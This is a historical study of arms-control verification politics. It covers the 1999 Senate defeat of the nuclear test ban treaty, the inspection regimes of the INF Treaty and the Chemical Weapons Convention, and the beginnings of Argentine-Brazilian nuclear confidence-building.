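Governments returned to the idea of a complete ban after the Cold War. In 1992 congressional Democrats forced President George H. W. Bush to accept a moratorium on American tests and a commitment to negotiate, and talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in 1994. Progress was slow, and the Acronym Institute reports that the draft at the end of the 1995 session ran to 97 pages, with over 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. The United States initially wanted the right to leave the treaty after ten years but dropped this demand. The nuclear powers also had to decide whether the ban would allow very small explosions. Britain, France and the United States settled on allowing none, a standard called "zero yield".

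The finished treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. If their data or a country's own intelligence suggest a secret explosion, a member can request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the request, and The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that some of the evidence the requesting country has to show them may be sensitive. The suspected country does not have the veto that Soviet negotiators had once wanted, but if it has many friends on the council, it might still be able to block the inspection. The United States had failed to get an easier procedure.

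The treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named countries with nuclear capabilities ratify it. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later.

### The vote of October 1999

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on the test ban treaty, and it made no progress for two years. According to *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008), Helms wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the treaty on missile defences and with the Kyoto climate agreement, both of which he expected to defeat.

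In the spring of 1999 another Republican, Jon Kyl of Arizona, began quietly collecting votes against the treaty. He and a few allies gave sympathetic colleagues briefing books and arranged calls from former defence secretaries and weapons scientists, and they avoided anyone who might reveal the effort. By the end of September Kyl had 42 firm opponents, eight more than he needed to block ratification.

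The Democrats did not know this. They were campaigning in public, with statements from scientists and generals, because they believed popular support would eventually force the Senate to consider the treaty. All 45 Democratic senators signed a letter to Helms in July. In September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to stay on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and block other business until the treaty got a hearing.

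On 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered the Democrats a vote on the treaty. It would come within about a week, after ten hours of debate and with almost no chance to amend the text. The White House advised the Democrats to refuse, but they bargained for a little more time and accepted the next day. They had demanded a vote for so long that they felt they could hardly turn one down, and some thought even a defeat would give them a good issue for the 2000 election. Joseph Biden said of the Republicans, "I think they may begin to see the Lord," hoping that they would hesitate when they had to reject the treaty in public.

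Helms's committee then held only one day of hearings, and the Armed Services Committee held three, mostly on how a permanent ban would affect American weapons. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the country's highest-ranking officer, told senators on 6 October that the world would be safer with the treaty, according to a government fact sheet, International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Thirty-two Nobel laureates had also said that the arsenal did not need test explosions. Six former Republican defence secretaries signed a letter opposing the treaty. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, who had issued a supportive statement in February 1998, now voiced doubts.

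Within days the Democrats realised they would lose and tried to stop the vote. Sixty-two senators, 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats, signed a letter asking for a delay. Lott would agree only if Clinton asked for a postponement in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back while he was president. Clinton sent the request but refused to make the promise. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, offered a softer pledge, which Kyl's group rejected.

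The Senate could still have avoided a vote on the treaty by rejecting the procedural motion needed to bring it up. The motion would have failed if just five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter had opposed it. Every Republican voted for it, including the four who later supported the treaty itself. John Warner, who had helped to organise the letter, explained that senators should never have to challenge their own leader.

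The treaty then lost on 13 October by 48 votes to 51. With 99 senators voting, it needed 66 to pass. Four of the 55 Republicans, about 7 per cent, voted in favour.

Much of this looks like partisan hostility. Bower thinks many conservatives wanted to punish a president they despised, a few months after the Senate had failed to remove him from office. Bhattacharya, in *Legislative-Executive Relations in U.S. Foreign Policy*, also stresses partisan conflict but faults the White House for a badly planned media campaign. Lott had to consider his own position too, because conservatives had turned on him after he voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. But partisanship explains the procedural vote better than Kyl's 42 treaty opponents. Several of the treaty's critics had serious arguments, and some of the Republicans who wanted a delay also opposed the treaty.

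### The opponents' case

Their most technical objection was that nobody could detect a very small explosion. In 2003, Burr and Montford put the limit of reliable detection at about one kiloton. A country that tested below that level, or muffled a somewhat larger bomb, might escape notice. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the Senate that if Americans scrupulously observed zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection, the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage". Inspectors could not do much about this, since the council would have little reason to send them where no instrument had recorded anything.

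Supporters answered that such small tests would be of limited use, and that the treaty would put stations in countries where the United States could not place its own instruments. The second point is a good argument that the treaty would improve detection, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson, who was comparing a country that obeys the ban with one that breaks it.

The other main objection concerned the American arsenal. Warheads age, and without test explosions the laboratories would have to judge their condition from computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear reaction. The government was spending about $4.5 billion a year on this work, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, described the programme as "an excellent bet" but "not a sure thing". Clinton had promised that the country would leave the treaty if its deterrent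 required it. Opponents doubted that any president would find it easy to leave, and they disliked making a permanent promise that relied on an unfinished programme.

The rushed timetable made these doubts harder to settle. Undecided senators had under two weeks to form a view on seismology and the ageing of warheads, so voting against a permanent commitment was a defensible choice for them. *Nuclear Weapons After the Cold War* (Helwich, 2011), a study of American arguments about nuclear policy, finds that restricted access to official debates and heavy use of technical language narrowed the public discussion.

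### A popular treaty that few people followed

The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 despite majority public support. *Poll Shows Support for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Remains Strong*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports a September 1997 poll for a pro-treaty coalition in which 70.3 per cent favoured Senate approval and 12.5 per cent opposed it. A week after the vote, Gallup (1999) found that even self-described conservatives backed the treaty, by 51 per cent to 40. Support in the 1997 poll was at the level Graham thought enough to make the American system act, but it did not secure Senate approval.

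The reason was mostly low salience. Pew Research Center (1999) found that Americans disapproved of the Senate's decision by 47 per cent to 26, but only 56 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women had heard anything about it. Fewer still knew why senators had voted as they did. Of those who had heard the reasons, 35 per cent approved of the rejection, compared with 21 per cent of those who hadn't, but more of them disapproved than approved. Al Gore made the treaty the subject of his first television advertisement in the 2000 presidential campaign, but other issues decided the election, as the Republicans had expected.

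In 2004 pollsters at the University of Maryland asked about the treaty again, in a survey on weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *Survey Says*, by the pollster Steven Kull, reports that 87 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to take part in a treaty prohibiting nuclear test explosions worldwide. Among Republicans the figure was 85 per cent, far above the 7 per cent of Republican senators who had voted yes. However, the poll came five years after the vote, and its question mentioned none of the treaty's drawbacks.

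Kull's team tried to allow for this by showing people two pairs of arguments for and against the treaty and then asking again. Support barely changed, moving to 84 per cent. Arguments had more effect on another question in the same survey. Most Republicans at first saw no need for new types of nuclear weapon, but 60 per cent favoured developing them after reading both sides. Support for the test ban was apparently firmer, although a modest majority expected it to do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

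However, 56 per cent of those surveyed believed the United States already belonged to the treaty, and voters who believed this had no reason to punish a senator for blocking it.

### Gallagher's thesis

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, asked why governments agree on verification for some accords but not others. Gallagher argued that judging another country's compliance is a political problem in itself, whereas the usual explanation had been the quality of the instruments and the hostility between countries. Those who want an accord look for a standard of verification that all the necessary supporters can accept, while opponents keep raising the standard. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification*, extends the history to the Clinton years and focuses on how coalitions form slowly within and across governments. On this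 account, a verification standard is a compromise that holds a coalition together, and it may collapse when the coalition breaks up.

Gallagher was not a neutral observer of the 1996 treaty. Gallagher's CV (Gallagher 2026) lists a year as executive director of the US government's task force on the treaty, starting in 2000, and then a long career at the Maryland centre that sponsored the 2004 poll.

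Some of the best evidence for the thesis comes from the years between the two votes. Officials had for decades named verification as the main obstacle to a comprehensive ban, but the Reagan administration announced that a ban was not an American priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. The administration also spent years renegotiating the verification of two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. Both superpowers had observed these treaties since 1977 without ratifying them. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) concluded from those talks that technical arguments can be misused to serve a political agenda.

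The 1963 treaty fits the thesis fairly well. The number of inspections under negotiation changed with what each government could accept, and in September 1961 Western leaders dropped their demand for international control of an atmospheric ban, mainly to score a point against Moscow. But a compromise on verification was only part of what held the Senate coalition together. The Joint Chiefs asked for better detection, but they also got a large testing programme, which had nothing to do with detecting Soviet violations.

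The thesis explains some of the opposition in 1999. The treaty had far more monitoring than the one the Senate approved in 1963, yet Kyl called it unverifiable. This was partly because it covered underground tests, which are harder to detect. But the standard for verification had also risen to near-certainty of detecting explosions of any size, and Lott's timetable gave supporters no chance to negotiate a lower one. Two years earlier, the White House had won over doubtful Republicans on the chemical weapons treaty by accepting more than two dozen conditions.

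The argument about the arsenal is harder to fit into this account, because better seismographs or quicker inspections would not have reassured senators who feared that American warheads would decay. Corden (2013) similarly notes that verification was only one of the issues, and that the treaty itself did not deal with another, the reliability of the weapons. The 1963 treaty let the laboratories and the military continue testing underground, whereas the treaty rejected in 1999 would have permanently ended their test explosions, however its inspection provisions were worded.

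Later events support the same conclusion. By 2013, 280 of the 321 planned monitoring sites had sensors, so detection was considerably better than when senators had complained about it, but the Senate did not take up the treaty again. As of 2026, the treaty is still before the Foreign Relations Committee. It has never entered into force because the United States and several others of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which President Putin presented as mirroring the American position.

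## Two treaties that let inspectors in: missiles in 1987 and chemicals in 1997

Between its two votes on nuclear testing, the Senate approved two treaties that brought foreign inspectors onto American soil. In May 1988 it voted 93 to 5 for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. In April 1997 it voted 74 to 26 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private factories as well as military sites to inspection. In both negotiations the United States first demanded very broad access, then reduced its demand after Moscow showed that it might agree.

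### What the missile inspectors could do

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. NATO worried most about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile whose three warheads could reach targets throughout Europe. The Soviet Union worried about the Pershing II and the cruise missiles that the United States had begun to station in Western Europe in response. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

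Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains how inspectors checked the lists and then watched the missiles being destroyed. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the yearly limits on inspections.

| Inspection | Purpose | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers at the listed sites | July and August 1988 |
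| Elimination | Watch crews burn, crush, cut up or launch the missiles | Three years, to May 1991 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a base or depot had ended its missile work | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
| Short-notice | Check that missiles had not returned to a listed site | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
| Continuous monitoring | Watch what left one missile plant in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors, for up to 13 years |

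For a short-notice inspection, the inspecting country gave 16 hours' warning that a team was coming but did not name the site until at least four hours after the team had landed. The hosts then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Up to ten inspectors could spend a day looking into any building or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. They carried measuring tapes, scales and radiation detectors, but their hosts took any photographs they wanted. Their reports recorded only facts, and governments decided whether those facts amounted to a violation.

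These visits covered only the listed sites, 133 Soviet and 31 American, some of them in allied countries. Five West European governments had to agree separately to admit Soviet inspectors to the American bases on their territory. The inspectors could not search an unlisted warehouse for a hidden missile. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, an American official who defended the arrangements admitted that nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden a missile somewhere.

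The hardest site to inspect was a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) reported that the two missiles had essentially the same lower stages and that satellites could not tell them apart. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked what came out of it, although they could not enter the production areas. The missiles left in sealed canisters. Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, recalled in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) that inspectors could open a few canisters a year. Statisticians thought this gave inspectors a good chance of catching a disguised SS-20. For the other canisters, the negotiators wrote an X-ray machine into the treaty before anyone had built one,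 and engineers later built it. Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made the Pershing II.

### How Washington came to ask for less

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), a substantial part of the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic. Gerard Smith had suspected Nixon of using the same tactic in the first strategic arms talks.

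This time the Soviets accepted, which surprised the Americans. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified American and Soviet documents, documents that surprise and shows that in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more verification than Washington was prepared to accept. American agencies now had to consider Soviet inspectors arriving under the same rules. Time magazine reported that summer that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were resisting the American proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors tramping through a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

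The American draft would have required the United States to let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's breakfast cereal factory if they demanded to check whether somebody was building missiles there. Glitman's colleagues called this the "Fruit Loops problem". Glitman said the draft had grown so broad because officials would imagine a way to cheat, write a rule to stop it, and then imagine a way around the rule, so nobody could ever call the text finished.

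In late August 1987 American negotiators presented a smaller inspection plan, with far fewer surprise inspections and no permanent inspectors at missile plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, officials explained that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate all the missiles instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads. A total ban is easier to check because a single missile proves a violation. On the same day Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, gave another reason for the change, saying that the Soviets must not be able to use inspection to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty.

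Both reasons were probably real. The switch to a total ban explains why the Americans no longer needed to count missiles leaving a factory that would close. But under a total ban, a cheat could keep missiles only in unlisted places, so the objections from the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon better explain why the Americans gave up looking there. Conservatives noticed this gap. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained that the new plan did not guarantee that the Soviets would not cheat, and Senator Orrin Hatch predicted a "hue and cry" for stronger measures.

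The Americans revived one of the demands they had dropped, for permanent inspectors at Votkinsk, because the plant would stay open to make the SS-25. They offered the Soviets equivalent rights at an American missile plant. Soviet negotiators held out until the last minutes of the final session in November. A senior American official said they had thought the offer was a bluff. Glitman fought over details, including which side could open the smaller box, because he did not want to tell Congress that Soviet inspectors could look at the smallest stage of a Pershing while Americans could not look into a container of the same size.

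Nobody can be sure how much access the Soviets would have given, because the United States never accepted their broadest offers. Glitman believed that some of the offers were propaganda, meant to make the Soviets look more open than the Americans. The National Security Archive takes the offers more seriously. In December, during talks on long-range weapons, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." The Soviets did open everything they had listed, and over 13 years American teams made 851 inspections, compared with 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states.

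### Why Moscow changed its position

Soviet officials could still learn a great deal from American newspapers and budget documents, so a new need to watch the Americans does not explain the change.

Until February 1987, Soviet negotiators refused to make an agreement on intermediate-range missiles without agreements on long-range missiles and on Reagan's plan for missile defence. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him in a memorandum to negotiate the three issues separately. Most of Yakovlev's argument was about American politics. He wrote that the right was strong in the administration, that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major new Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its image in Europe.

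The Politburo agreed the next day. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet case against the Baruch Plan in 1946, formally made the proposal. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, argued that it would help restore trust among Europeans. Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty mainly as a step towards halving long-range weapons, and he made a major concession to get it. He gave up 239 new SS-23 missiles that, by the Soviet account, had a range of only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty. Many officers resented this, but the military supported the treaty as a whole because it removed American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

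Christopher Ford, an American official who worked on the treaty in its last years, argues in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025) that Moscow negotiated seriously only after NATO had deployed missiles of its own. The Soviet military's reasons for supporting the treaty fit this argument well. But the first of those missiles arrived in 1983, and earlier Soviet leaders faced them without opening any bases to inspectors. The change of leader seems to have mattered at least as much, which is the pattern Vaynman's 2026 book describes.

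Public opinion had some influence on these decisions, mostly in Western Europe. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, removed one of the last obstacles in August 1987 by promising to scrap 72 old Pershing IA missiles. Time noted that West Germans strongly favoured an agreement and would probably have blamed Kohl for blocking one. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party newspaper Pravda published a poll shortly before the December summit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet public backs superpower summit, but has some doubts on nuclear forces*, 37 per cent thought the treaty would strengthen Soviet security, 43 per cent thought it would at least do no harm, and 8 per cent thought it would endanger the country. These answers are weak evidence of independent opinion, and they came ten months after the Politburo's decision.

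### Popular support without much trust

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Two days later, interviewers began calling 1,826 American adults for the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*. Of those polled, 72 per cent wanted the Senate to approve the treaty and 11 per cent were opposed. They also favoured "more extensive on-site inspections" by three to one, both by Americans in the Soviet Union and by Soviets in the United States. Unlike Evan's 1958 question, this one mentioned foreign inspectors in the respondent's own country.

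People were much less sure that inspection would work. Those who thought the United States could verify Soviet compliance outnumbered those who did not by only five points. Nearly half wanted to be completely certain that the Soviets were complying, while almost as many would accept less certainty to get a treaty. In May 1988 another poll, reported by Stars and Stripes (1988), found overwhelming support for nuclear treaties between the superpowers, although 61 per cent said the Soviets could not be trusted to keep them. Many Americans, then, supported treaties without trusting the Soviets, and they may have wanted inspectors because of that distrust.

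The treaty also seems to have mattered to voters, unlike the 1996 test ban. Nearly a quarter of Republicans and independents said they would vote for the Democratic presidential candidate for that reason alone if conservative Republican senators blocked the treaty. Far fewer would probably have done so in November, after a year of other news. But the poll appeared as Bob Dole, then running for the Republican nomination, endorsed the treaty after a long delay, with Reagan standing beside him.

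Conservative leaders were more hostile to the treaty than Republican voters were. All the Republican presidential candidates except Dole and Vice President George Bush opposed it as it stood. Richard Nixon, Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft objected that it would remove nuclear weapons from Europe and leave the Soviet advantage in conventional forces untouched. The public partly agreed, and by 47 per cent to 36 thought Reagan should first have insisted on conventional cuts. But only 7 per cent of Republicans agreed that Reagan had betrayed his earliest supporters, and 78 per cent disagreed.

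### The vote of 93 to 5

The Democratic-controlled Senate examined the treaty for five months. Its committees found ambiguities that the administration had missed, and Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle them with Shevardnadze. Jesse Helms led the opponents and at one point argued that Gorbachev, as a party official, had no authority to sign for the Soviet government. The opponents tried ten times to change the text, but no amendment won more than 26 votes. "I would admit that I am licked," Helms said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text*.

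Supporters of the INF Treaty had expected about ten senators to vote against it, but only five did. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* lists them as Helms, three other conservative Republicans and one conservative Democrat, Ernest Hollings. Democrats had hurried the vote so that Reagan could exchange the ratification papers in Moscow the following week, while some Republicans were content to let the debate continue during his visit. In return, the Democrats got a condition, backed by twenty Republicans, that no president may change the Senate's understanding of a treaty without Senate approval. The Democrats had in mind the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret.

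The main division was therefore inside the president's party. Democrats who disliked much of Reagan's foreign policy voted for the treaty because they had already wanted such an agreement. Most Republicans voted for it because Reagan had negotiated it and their voters approved. On the way to the airport after the summit, Bush told Gorbachev that a Republican president could get agreements with Moscow approved more easily than a Democrat could.

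### Opening private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in January 1993, posed a harder problem for inspectors because many ingredients of poison gas, unlike a Pershing missile, are also ordinary industrial products. Annexes to the convention sort chemicals into three schedules, which the U.S. Congress copied into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas but also has commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a choking gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

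Companies declare what they produce above certain quantities. On routine visits, inspectors check these declarations and look for signs that a plant has made any Schedule 1 chemical. They give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and at least five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant.

The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Under the 1996 test ban, by contrast, a council must approve an inspection before it can go ahead. The accused government can't refuse a challenge inspection, but it can limit what inspectors see through what the convention calls managed access. Its officials may cover equipment, lock away papers and log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If they restrict access, they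 must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way. The government can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

American policy on these inspections changed as it had in the missile talks. In 1984 Bush, then vice president, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have opened government-controlled sites at 24 hours' notice. In August 1987 Shevardnadze himself proposed very strict inspection of chemical weapons sites, and American officials began to worry about their own secrets. In 1991, with Bush as president, the United States proposed a weaker form of challenge inspection.

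The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, helped make the rules tolerable for its members. Its experts advised the negotiators through the 1980s, mainly on what firms would have to declare and how inspectors would protect trade secrets, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year.

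Their support is still credible despite that interest, because the companies were in the best position to know what an inspector might steal. Opponents answered that the association represented the large producers, and that thousands of smaller firms might also have to file declarations or receive inspectors.

### Helms and the conditions of 1997

Helms had far more power over the chemical treaty than over the missile treaty, because he became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995. He argued that the countries most likely to use poison gas would either stay out or cheat, and that inspectors could not catch the cheaters. The Clinton administration withdrew the treaty during the 1996 election campaign, then spent early 1997 negotiating conditions with Helms, Lott and other senators. On 18 April it announced that it would merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State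 Department, part of a reorganisation of the foreign policy agencies that Helms had long demanded.

The two sides agreed on 28 conditions. Some concerned defence against chemical attack and the cost of the OPCW. Others dealt with inspectors, including the ban on exporting samples and the warrant rule for challenge inspections. Helms wanted five more, including one that would have kept the United States out until Russia ratified. The administration thought these would wreck the treaty, and on 24 April the Senate voted to remove each of them.

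The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty by 74 to 26, seven votes more than it needed. All 45 Democrats voted in favour, and the Republicans split 29 to 26. Thirty months later, with the same president and the same 55 to 45 Republican majority, only four Republicans supported the nuclear test ban. Part of the difference was hostility to Clinton, which had grown during the impeachment. But in 1997 senators also had weeks to bargain over conditions, and manufacturers were asking them to vote yes. They could also tell conservatives at home that Reagan's government had started the treaty and Bush's had signed it. We can't tell from the vote counts which of these mattered most.

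### What the 1998 law took back

The implementing law of October 1998 went further than the conditions. It lets the president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" on national security grounds, so the power covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. Another section makes it an offence to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection, so a plant manager may not block inspectors.

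According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Judiciary Committee added both the president's power to refuse inspections and the ban on exporting samples while revising the bill. The treaty's supporters accepted the bill and planned to remove the two provisions when the House and Senate negotiated a final version. They couldn't, because Congress put the text unchanged into its spending bill. The supporters considered the president's power the worse provision, since the threat of a challenge inspection means little if a government can refuse it.

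The ban on exporting samples protects trade secrets, but it means that inspectors who find a suspicious residue can analyse it only on the spot or in an American laboratory. Other governments may not believe an American laboratory that clears an American plant, just as the United States would not rely on a Russian laboratory to clear a Russian plant.

Congress also protected companies by letting them sue the US government if they lose trade secrets through an inspection. Once a company has presented a plausible case, the government must disprove the claim. If a court holds the government liable for what an inspector did, the law imposes sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years, including frozen assets and a ban on landing a private aircraft in the United States. A foreign government that knowingly helped leak the secrets faces at least five years of sanctions on arms sales and aid.

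The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which contained draft rules on samples, records and inspections, did not appear until July 1999, more than two years after ratification.

### Who had to be satisfied

Reagan had spent years attacking arms control agreements as unverifiable, which made his own 1987 missile treaty easier for conservatives to accept. Clinton had no such reputation. To win support for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, he had to rely on the credibility of Reagan, Bush, the generals and eventually Dole, and 26 Republican senators still voted against it.

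Industry's consent mattered much more for chemicals than for missiles. Missile makers worked for the Pentagon, so the objections to Soviet inspectors came mostly from officials. Chemical companies sold to private customers and could have turned senators in dozens of states against the chemical treaty. Drug companies distrusted a proposal to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, and it failed in 2001.

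For both treaties, the organisations with secrets to protect helped set the limits on inspectors' access. The American agency that ran the missile inspections had a deputy director for counterintelligence, whom the director of the FBI selected, according to an official history on the site of the Federation of American Scientists. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between inspection and secrecy. Limits on access did fairly little to weaken verification of the missile treaty. A hidden SS-20 would have been hard to keep reliable without test flights, which satellites and radar could detect, and American experts thought the missiles would be obsolete after about 13 years. Limits on searching unlisted sites weaken verification of the chemical treaty more, because a hidden stock of nerve agent needs no test flights and a small plant can replace it.

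### What became of the two inspection systems

The missile inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, but the ban on the missiles continued. Russia first tested a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. According to Ford, the Obama administration did not raise the test with Moscow until 2013 and announced the violation in 2014. Some Republicans suspected officials of hiding the test until the Senate had approved New START in 2010. Officials denied this, and Ford reports that intelligence analysts he knows say the evidence took a long time to assess.

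Two former heads of the American inspection agency wrote in Defense One (2020) that failed inspections did not end the 1987 treaty. They were defending their own work, but the timing supports them, since no inspector had visited for seven years when Russia first tested the missile. Inspectors might still have missed it, because they had rights to visit only listed sites from the 1980s, and a new missile need not have passed through any of them.

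President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty. That winter, Steven Kull's group at the University of Maryland briefed 1,131 registered voters and showed them arguments for and against leaving. Two-thirds opposed withdrawal, as did a slight majority of Trump voters, according to Voice of the People's *Two-Thirds Oppose US Withdrawal From Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty, New Survey Finds*. The United States still withdrew. Withdrawal needed no Senate vote, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave formal notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records. Ford wrote that by December 2025 the United States was developing several conventionally armed missiles of the kind the treaty had banned and had announced plans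 to send some to Germany.

The chemical convention is still in force, and 193 countries belong to it. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last that any member had declared. The convention has worked much less well against governments that lie. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up a declared stockpile under OPCW supervision, but investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Even then, no member demanded a challenge inspection. Inspectors got wider access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. U.S. law still allows the president to turn inspectors away.

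## Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear programmes to each other

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Ten years earlier both countries had been secretly working on enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. Neither had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

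The fullest account of how Argentina and Brazil came to open their nuclear programmes to each other comes from the negotiators. In 2012 former diplomats and nuclear officials spent three days in Rio de Janeiro answering historians' questions about newly declassified documents. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript as *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* and warned that the participants tended to make events sound smoother than the documents show.

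### Two secret programmes

From 1967 to 1979 Argentina and Brazil quarrelled over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned on the Paraná River just upstream of Argentina. Each army had plans for a war with the other. After the governments settled the dispute, Brazil's military president, João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires in May 1980, the first Brazilian president to do so since 1935. He signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the Argentine junta that provided for technical exchanges but not for inspection.

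A 1978 US law had given the two military governments a common grievance by blocking nuclear exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear work to the IAEA. Both responded by trying to enrich uranium themselves. Argentina began a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil started what became known as its "parallel" programme, in which the army, navy and air force each ran their own laboratories. According to Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015), this duplication reflected rivalry over tight budgets more than any strategic plan.

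Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, after telling the Brazilian president by letter. The news surprised Brazilian officials but did not frighten them much. A diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the enrichment site and concluded that it lacked the electricity to run its compressors on a significant scale. Argentine officials were also fairly relaxed about Brazil. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978 and had lost a war to Britain in 1982, so Brazil was not their main worry.

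### Presidents visit the plants

In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, proposed mutual nuclear inspections to the governments of Argentina and Brazil as a way to calm foreign suspicion. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea at once, but the Argentine junta was interested. Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian elected president of Argentina in 1983, revived the idea in early 1985.

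Brazil was also returning to civilian rule, but its break with the military was less complete. Its president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died before taking office, and the presidency went to his running mate, José Sarney, an old-style politician with close ties to the military. Sarney's government turned down Alfonsín's inspection system and agreed only to a joint working group.

The two presidents first met after an unpromising few months. In September 1985 Brazil's army minister, General Leônidas Gonçalves, publicly supported building nuclear weapons. In October Argentina reported that Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín went to the meeting despite knowing about both episodes.

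| Date | Visit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1985 | Alfonsín to the Itaipu dam | Declaration of peaceful purposes and a joint working group |
| July 1987 | Sarney to the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant | Promise to reduce nuclear secrecy |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín to Brazil's Aramar enrichment plant | The working group became a permanent committee |
| November 1988 | Sarney to Argentina's Ezeiza reprocessing plant | Plan for a joint reactor, which the two countries never built |

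The Itaipu visit was symbolic, and each side later credited its own president with the idea. The visits to the nuclear plants mattered more because no international inspector had access to those plants. When Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, Brazilian officials realised at once that they would have to open Aramar in return. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, remembered worrying that Brazil would seem less advanced than Argentina.

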